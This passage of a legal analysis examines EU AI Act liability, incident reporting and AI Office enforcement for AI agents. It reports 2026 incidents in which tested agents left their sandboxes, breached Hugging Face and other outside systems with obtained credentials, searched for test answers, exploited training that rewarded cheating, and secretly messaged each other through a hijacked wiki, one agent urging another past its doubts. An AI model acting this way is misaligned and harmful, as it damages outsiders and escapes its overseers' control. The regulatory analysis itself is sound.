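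Gardhouse and colleagues are less confident, because each company controls only part of the risk. They point to the United States, where software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users who had little practical control. A small shop will usually have to accept the software firm's standard terms, and the software firm has already accepted the model company's. If both sets of terms cap liability at the fees paid, the shop bears most of the loss.

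The amounts may also be too small to sue over. The shop has 360 extra kettles, worth €9,000. If the wholesaler takes them back for a 20% fee, the shop loses €1,800. An expert's report on which of the two agents misread "40" could easily cost more than that. Thousands of shops could each lose as much without any court examining the cause.

The shop can't claim under the Product Liability Directive, which doesn't cover a business's purely financial losses. In a consumer's claim, a court can order the software firm to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the agent was defective if the firm refuses. But the firm only has to disclose evidence it has, so it can't be made to produce a log it never kept. A court may still ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove.

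Contracts can therefore fill much of the gap when the companies involved dealt with each other, lost enough to make a claim worthwhile and kept good records. They do much less for outsiders and for small losses. The most useful addition would be a short rule requiring deployers to log the answers to the five questions in the table for any agent that a business allows to spend money or delete other people's data, whatever its risk class. Deployers would have to store these logs where the agent cannot change them. The buyer whose order record was deleted during the recall could then ask the shop to look up the deletion, and the shop could not reply that it had no record of her.

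## Incident reports and orders to withdraw a model

An activity log is of little use to a regulator who doesn't know that anything went wrong. The AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) and of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55(1)(c)) to report serious incidents. Article 55(1)(c) had its first real test in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached other organisations' computer systems during testing.

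### What companies must report, and how fast

Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, treats a malfunction or other event involving an AI system as a serious incident if it "directly or indirectly" causes one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
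- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition suits agents well because it applies whether an output or an action caused the harm. It would cover a recruitment agent that systematically rejected women, since EU equality law protects a fundamental right. It almost certainly wouldn't cover the deletion of one order record. Deleting a whole customer database is harder to judge, because the Act doesn't specify whether data counts as property.

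Under Article 73, the provider reports to the national market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadlines start once the provider has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The first report may be incomplete. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider.

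When an AI agent causes an incident, it can be hard to tell even which country the incident happened in. If a Spanish employer's AI recruitment agent runs on a server in Ireland and wrongly rejects applicants in Poland, the provider could plausibly report to the authority in any of the three countries.

The provider must also investigate the incident. Before informing the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An agent with a memory alters itself whenever it runs, so the provider should stop the agent and save a copy before investigating.

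Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the provider to report to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. It doesn't specify a number of days. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for companies that have signed it. The table combines these with the deadlines for high-risk systems, which the practical guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* summarises.

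| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report them. After the first report, they must send the AI Office an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

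Article 73 will have little practical effect until the high-risk duties start in December 2027. For the 2026 incidents, the AI Act could require reports only under Article 55(1)(c).

### The incidents of 2026

RubyGems is a registry of software packages for the programming language Ruby. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked it in May, according to researchers cited in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files.

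OpenAI's part in the attack became public on 11 September, when the researchers published their findings. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but only for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A week later, the European Commission told Euractiv that it knew of the case but had received no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

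In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that while its models were taking a test of hacking ability, they searched for the answers outside their isolated test environment. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials to the company's messaging platform. They also used four accounts on four other services, according to an earlier OpenAI statement (2026).

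Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI also reported the case to the AI Office, as Euractiv confirms.

Anthropic disclosed that one of its recent models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) dates the incident to the summer. Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that, according to Google, the model treated the credentials it used as within the scope of the test.

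OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents on 16 September, along with a new internal process for reporting them, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19, by Fortune's count.

The Code's deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. This makes it hard to judge whether a large company reported in time, because its staff learn things at different times. One OpenAI team saw an agent use the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what that meant. If OpenAI learned about RubyGems only from the researchers, and if the case was a serious cybersecurity breach, the five days to report it ended on 16 September, two days before the Commission's confirmation appeared. The report was due sooner if staff already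 knew about RubyGems.

### Can the Act reach a model that nobody has sold?

Some dispute the European Commission's view that a provider's duties run from pre-training to retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model before its release. He argued that the Act is product legislation and depends on events such as "placing on the market". However, a model can damage somebody's systems before any such event.

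The text of the EU AI Act partly supports each side. Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Recital 115 goes further, stating that providers should report a serious incident caused by the "development or use" of a model. Providers may also have to notify the Commission of a model above the computing threshold even before training ends.

On the other hand, unreleased prototypes fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 2(8) also excludes testing and development before release from the Act, and a recital can't override an article. This exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines those as tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its models to test themselves on Hugging Face.

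The two sides are easiest to reconcile when a company eventually releases the model. The provider's duties can then cover training as well, so before release the provider would have to take into account an incident that happened during testing. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

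Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship, also took part. They reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The exclusion in Article 2(8) is for testing before release, so it should not cover further tests of a model already on the market. The AI Office therefore has a sound basis for jurisdiction over at least part of the case.

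The prototype might be covered too. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission treats whatever a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If OpenAI built the prototype from the same run as a released model, the Commission could regard both as one model already on the market. OpenAI has said the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not show whether the two share a training run.

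| Case | Does Article 55(1)(c) apply? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, if the harm was serious; for the prototype, only on the Commission's reading |
| RubyGems | If the models were unreleased, only on the Commission's reading; seriousness also disputed |
| Medicare portal | Doubtful, since the direct effects were minor |
| Anthropic's and Google's tests | Depends on whether the models were already on the market and how serious the harm was |

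An incident must also be serious to be reportable under the Act, and unauthorised access is not on the Act's list of serious harms. A hack qualifies only if it leads to one of those harms, for example by exposing personal data in breach of EU law. The Code covers hacks more clearly, with a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but it binds only companies that have signed it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

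Excluding unreleased models would leave a serious gap, because companies often test them with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. A law that applies only once a model is on the market may therefore miss the version with fewer safeguards.

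The argument for the exclusion is that researchers need to run dangerous tests to find dangerous abilities, and a duty to report every odd result might discourage them. But Article 55(1)(c) doesn't require a report for a test that stays inside the laboratory, and this argument is much weaker once a model has entered someone else's servers.

Article 55(1)(c) works as written for released models, including when their providers test them further. For models that a company keeps to itself, it works only if the courts accept the Commission's reading. The legislature could settle the question with one sentence extending the reporting duty to any model, released or not, that causes a serious incident outside its developer's own systems.

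### Incidents without measurable harm

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown that they stole anything or caused measurable damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case falls under neither the Code's deadline for security breaches nor its deadline for serious harm. OpenAI treated it as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and used its ordinary security procedures only for the Hugging Face case.

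Press reports conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived but declined to give its date. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. Outside researchers, not regulators, found the posts. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet about the incident for weeks.

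*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition of an incident that also includes events that could have caused harm, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses.

The Hugging Face case shows what such reports might achieve. In May, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and on 26 May they first got onto the internet from that server. They started using Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. A report in late May would have given OpenAI's leaders, and perhaps the AI Office, six weeks to ask how well the test environment was isolated.

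A duty to report every near miss would give a small office more reports than it could handle, because agents often do unexpected things. A narrower rule could require a report only when a model goes beyond the limits its testers set and reaches someone else's system. That rule would cover the wiki incident, but not an agent that cheated on an internal exam.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 allows it to request documents and information. If that information is insufficient, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself and demand access to the model.

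The strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". These are worded as requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for the transparency duties. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists recall as a measure for serious cases.

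The AI Office supervises only some agents. It enforces transparency duties and bans on certain practices when one company provides both the AI system and the model inside it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities cover most other systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. If a small software firm builds a refund agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents blur this division, which may slow intervention.

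### The enforcement record so far

Soares reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. It asked how they protect their models against security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the requests "a necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act.

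In October, Commissioner Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed were almost the same as in the first round, so it is not entirely clear how far the new requests went beyond it.

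The change from voluntary documents to formal requests still matters because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. An inadequate answer also gives the Office grounds to do its own evaluation of the model.

On 16 November the Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, on its enforcement work and recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No fine or recall had become public by then.

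The Office had held its powers for less than four months, so it is too early to call this record weak. Its capacity is a more lasting concern, because the evaluation unit has 36 people and more than 30 providers to question, or about one evaluator per company. OpenAI needed more than five weeks to publish a full report on the Hugging Face attack, even with all its own records and help from the security company CrowdStrike. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. A single inquiry of that size could occupy much of the Office's unit.

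The Office also depends on companies and outsiders to tell it about incidents. It can ask good questions about an incident it knows of, but it had little chance of discovering the wiki or RubyGems cases by itself. The Code requires providers to follow media reports and accept tips from outsiders, but this helps the Office only if the provider passes the information on.

### What a recall achieves

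Withdrawing a model keeps it from reaching new customers, and recalling it disables it for existing ones. Both work quickly when the provider runs the model on its own servers, because it can switch off access. A provider can't do that with copies people have downloaded.

A recall of the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack would achieve nothing. OpenAI never offered the model to customers, and by 28 July, before the AI Office's new powers began, it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

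Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restrictions one of the strongest tools in the Act but sees a way around them. A company can say that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. If it trains and tests the new model in the same way, the behaviour may return. The incidents at three companies suggest that the problem is not limited to one model.

Pandit would rather ask which powers can prevent the next incident. He suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments in the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Regulators could also specify which safeguards they may demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company solves its safety problems.

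A regulator could adopt measures from OpenAI's own response. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that involves tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

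OpenAI could drop these promises when they become inconvenient, but Article 93(3) lets the Commission make a provider's commitments on systemic risk legally binding. Unlike a recall, a binding commitment to monitor all tests of a certain kind would carry over to the next model. Whether the Act covers unreleased models is disputed, though, so OpenAI could still argue that it does not cover how the company tests them.

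Recalls also affect people who did nothing wrong. If the Commission recalled a model that thousands of shops used for refunds, the shops' agents would stop working or switch to another model overnight. A recruitment agent would probably need a new conformity assessment after switching models. A regulator may accept this disruption if the model is dangerous, but it makes recall a poor response to a fault that the provider can fix by removing one tool or permission.

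Article 93 therefore works as written when a dangerous model is on the market and its provider can switch it off. The power to recall doesn't work for models that never leave the company. The Commission could still protect outsiders from those models by requiring safeguards, but only if its view of the model's lifecycle prevails.

### When no single component caused the harm

OpenAI found several causes for the attack on Hugging Face. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating. The agents kept working on tasks that looked impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that its customers get, and staff had missed early warnings.

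The agents also influenced one another. One agent paused because it doubted whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Nobody could name one faulty component, since both agents contributed and each had learned its habits in training.

This did not prevent a report, because OpenAI had trained the models and run the test. In ordinary use, different companies may own the parts. Suppose an employer uses one firm's agent to read CVs and another's to rank applicants, and both run on a third company's model. After an update to the model, the first agent starts leaving out foreign diplomas. The ranking agent treats the missing diplomas as missing qualifications, and applicants educated abroad stop reaching the shortlist.

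The words "directly or indirectly" are broad enough to cover both agents, but Article 73's deadlines depend on a reasonable likelihood that the provider's own system caused the harm. If each of the three companies sees a one-in-three chance that its part was to blame, each may decide that this isn't likely enough to report, even though the combination certainly caused the harm.

The model company might have to report under Article 55(1)(c), but only if its model is classified as having systemic risk. It would probably know the least about the applicants. The employer sees the shortlist and must inform a provider once it identifies a serious incident, but may not know which one.

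The Code avoids much of this by starting a provider's deadline when the provider knows its model was involved. Article 73 could follow the same rule for agents. Each provider whose agent took part would send a short first report with the relevant logs, and the authority would combine them before anyone had to prove the cause. The Act already allows incomplete first reports. The European Commission also accepts that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a similar assurance for agents would make early reports less risky.

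Once a cause is known, authorities and courts still have to decide what the provider should have done about it. Gori notes that under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether an AI company need only say that it did not want an incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Examining prevention is a much better test for agents, because developers rarely intend such incidents. A regulator would need evidence like OpenAI's finding that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have caught the attack in time.

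Article 73 works as written when one provider controls a high-risk agent and can see the harm. It needs the rule on involvement when several companies' agents act together. It also needs a way to count small harms. According to the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission's first aim for the article is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. A fault that wrongly rejects one applicant at each of a thousand employers is such a pattern, but each employer may see only one doubtful decision. Only the provider is in a position to add these decisions up, and the final guidance should require it to report when the total is serious.
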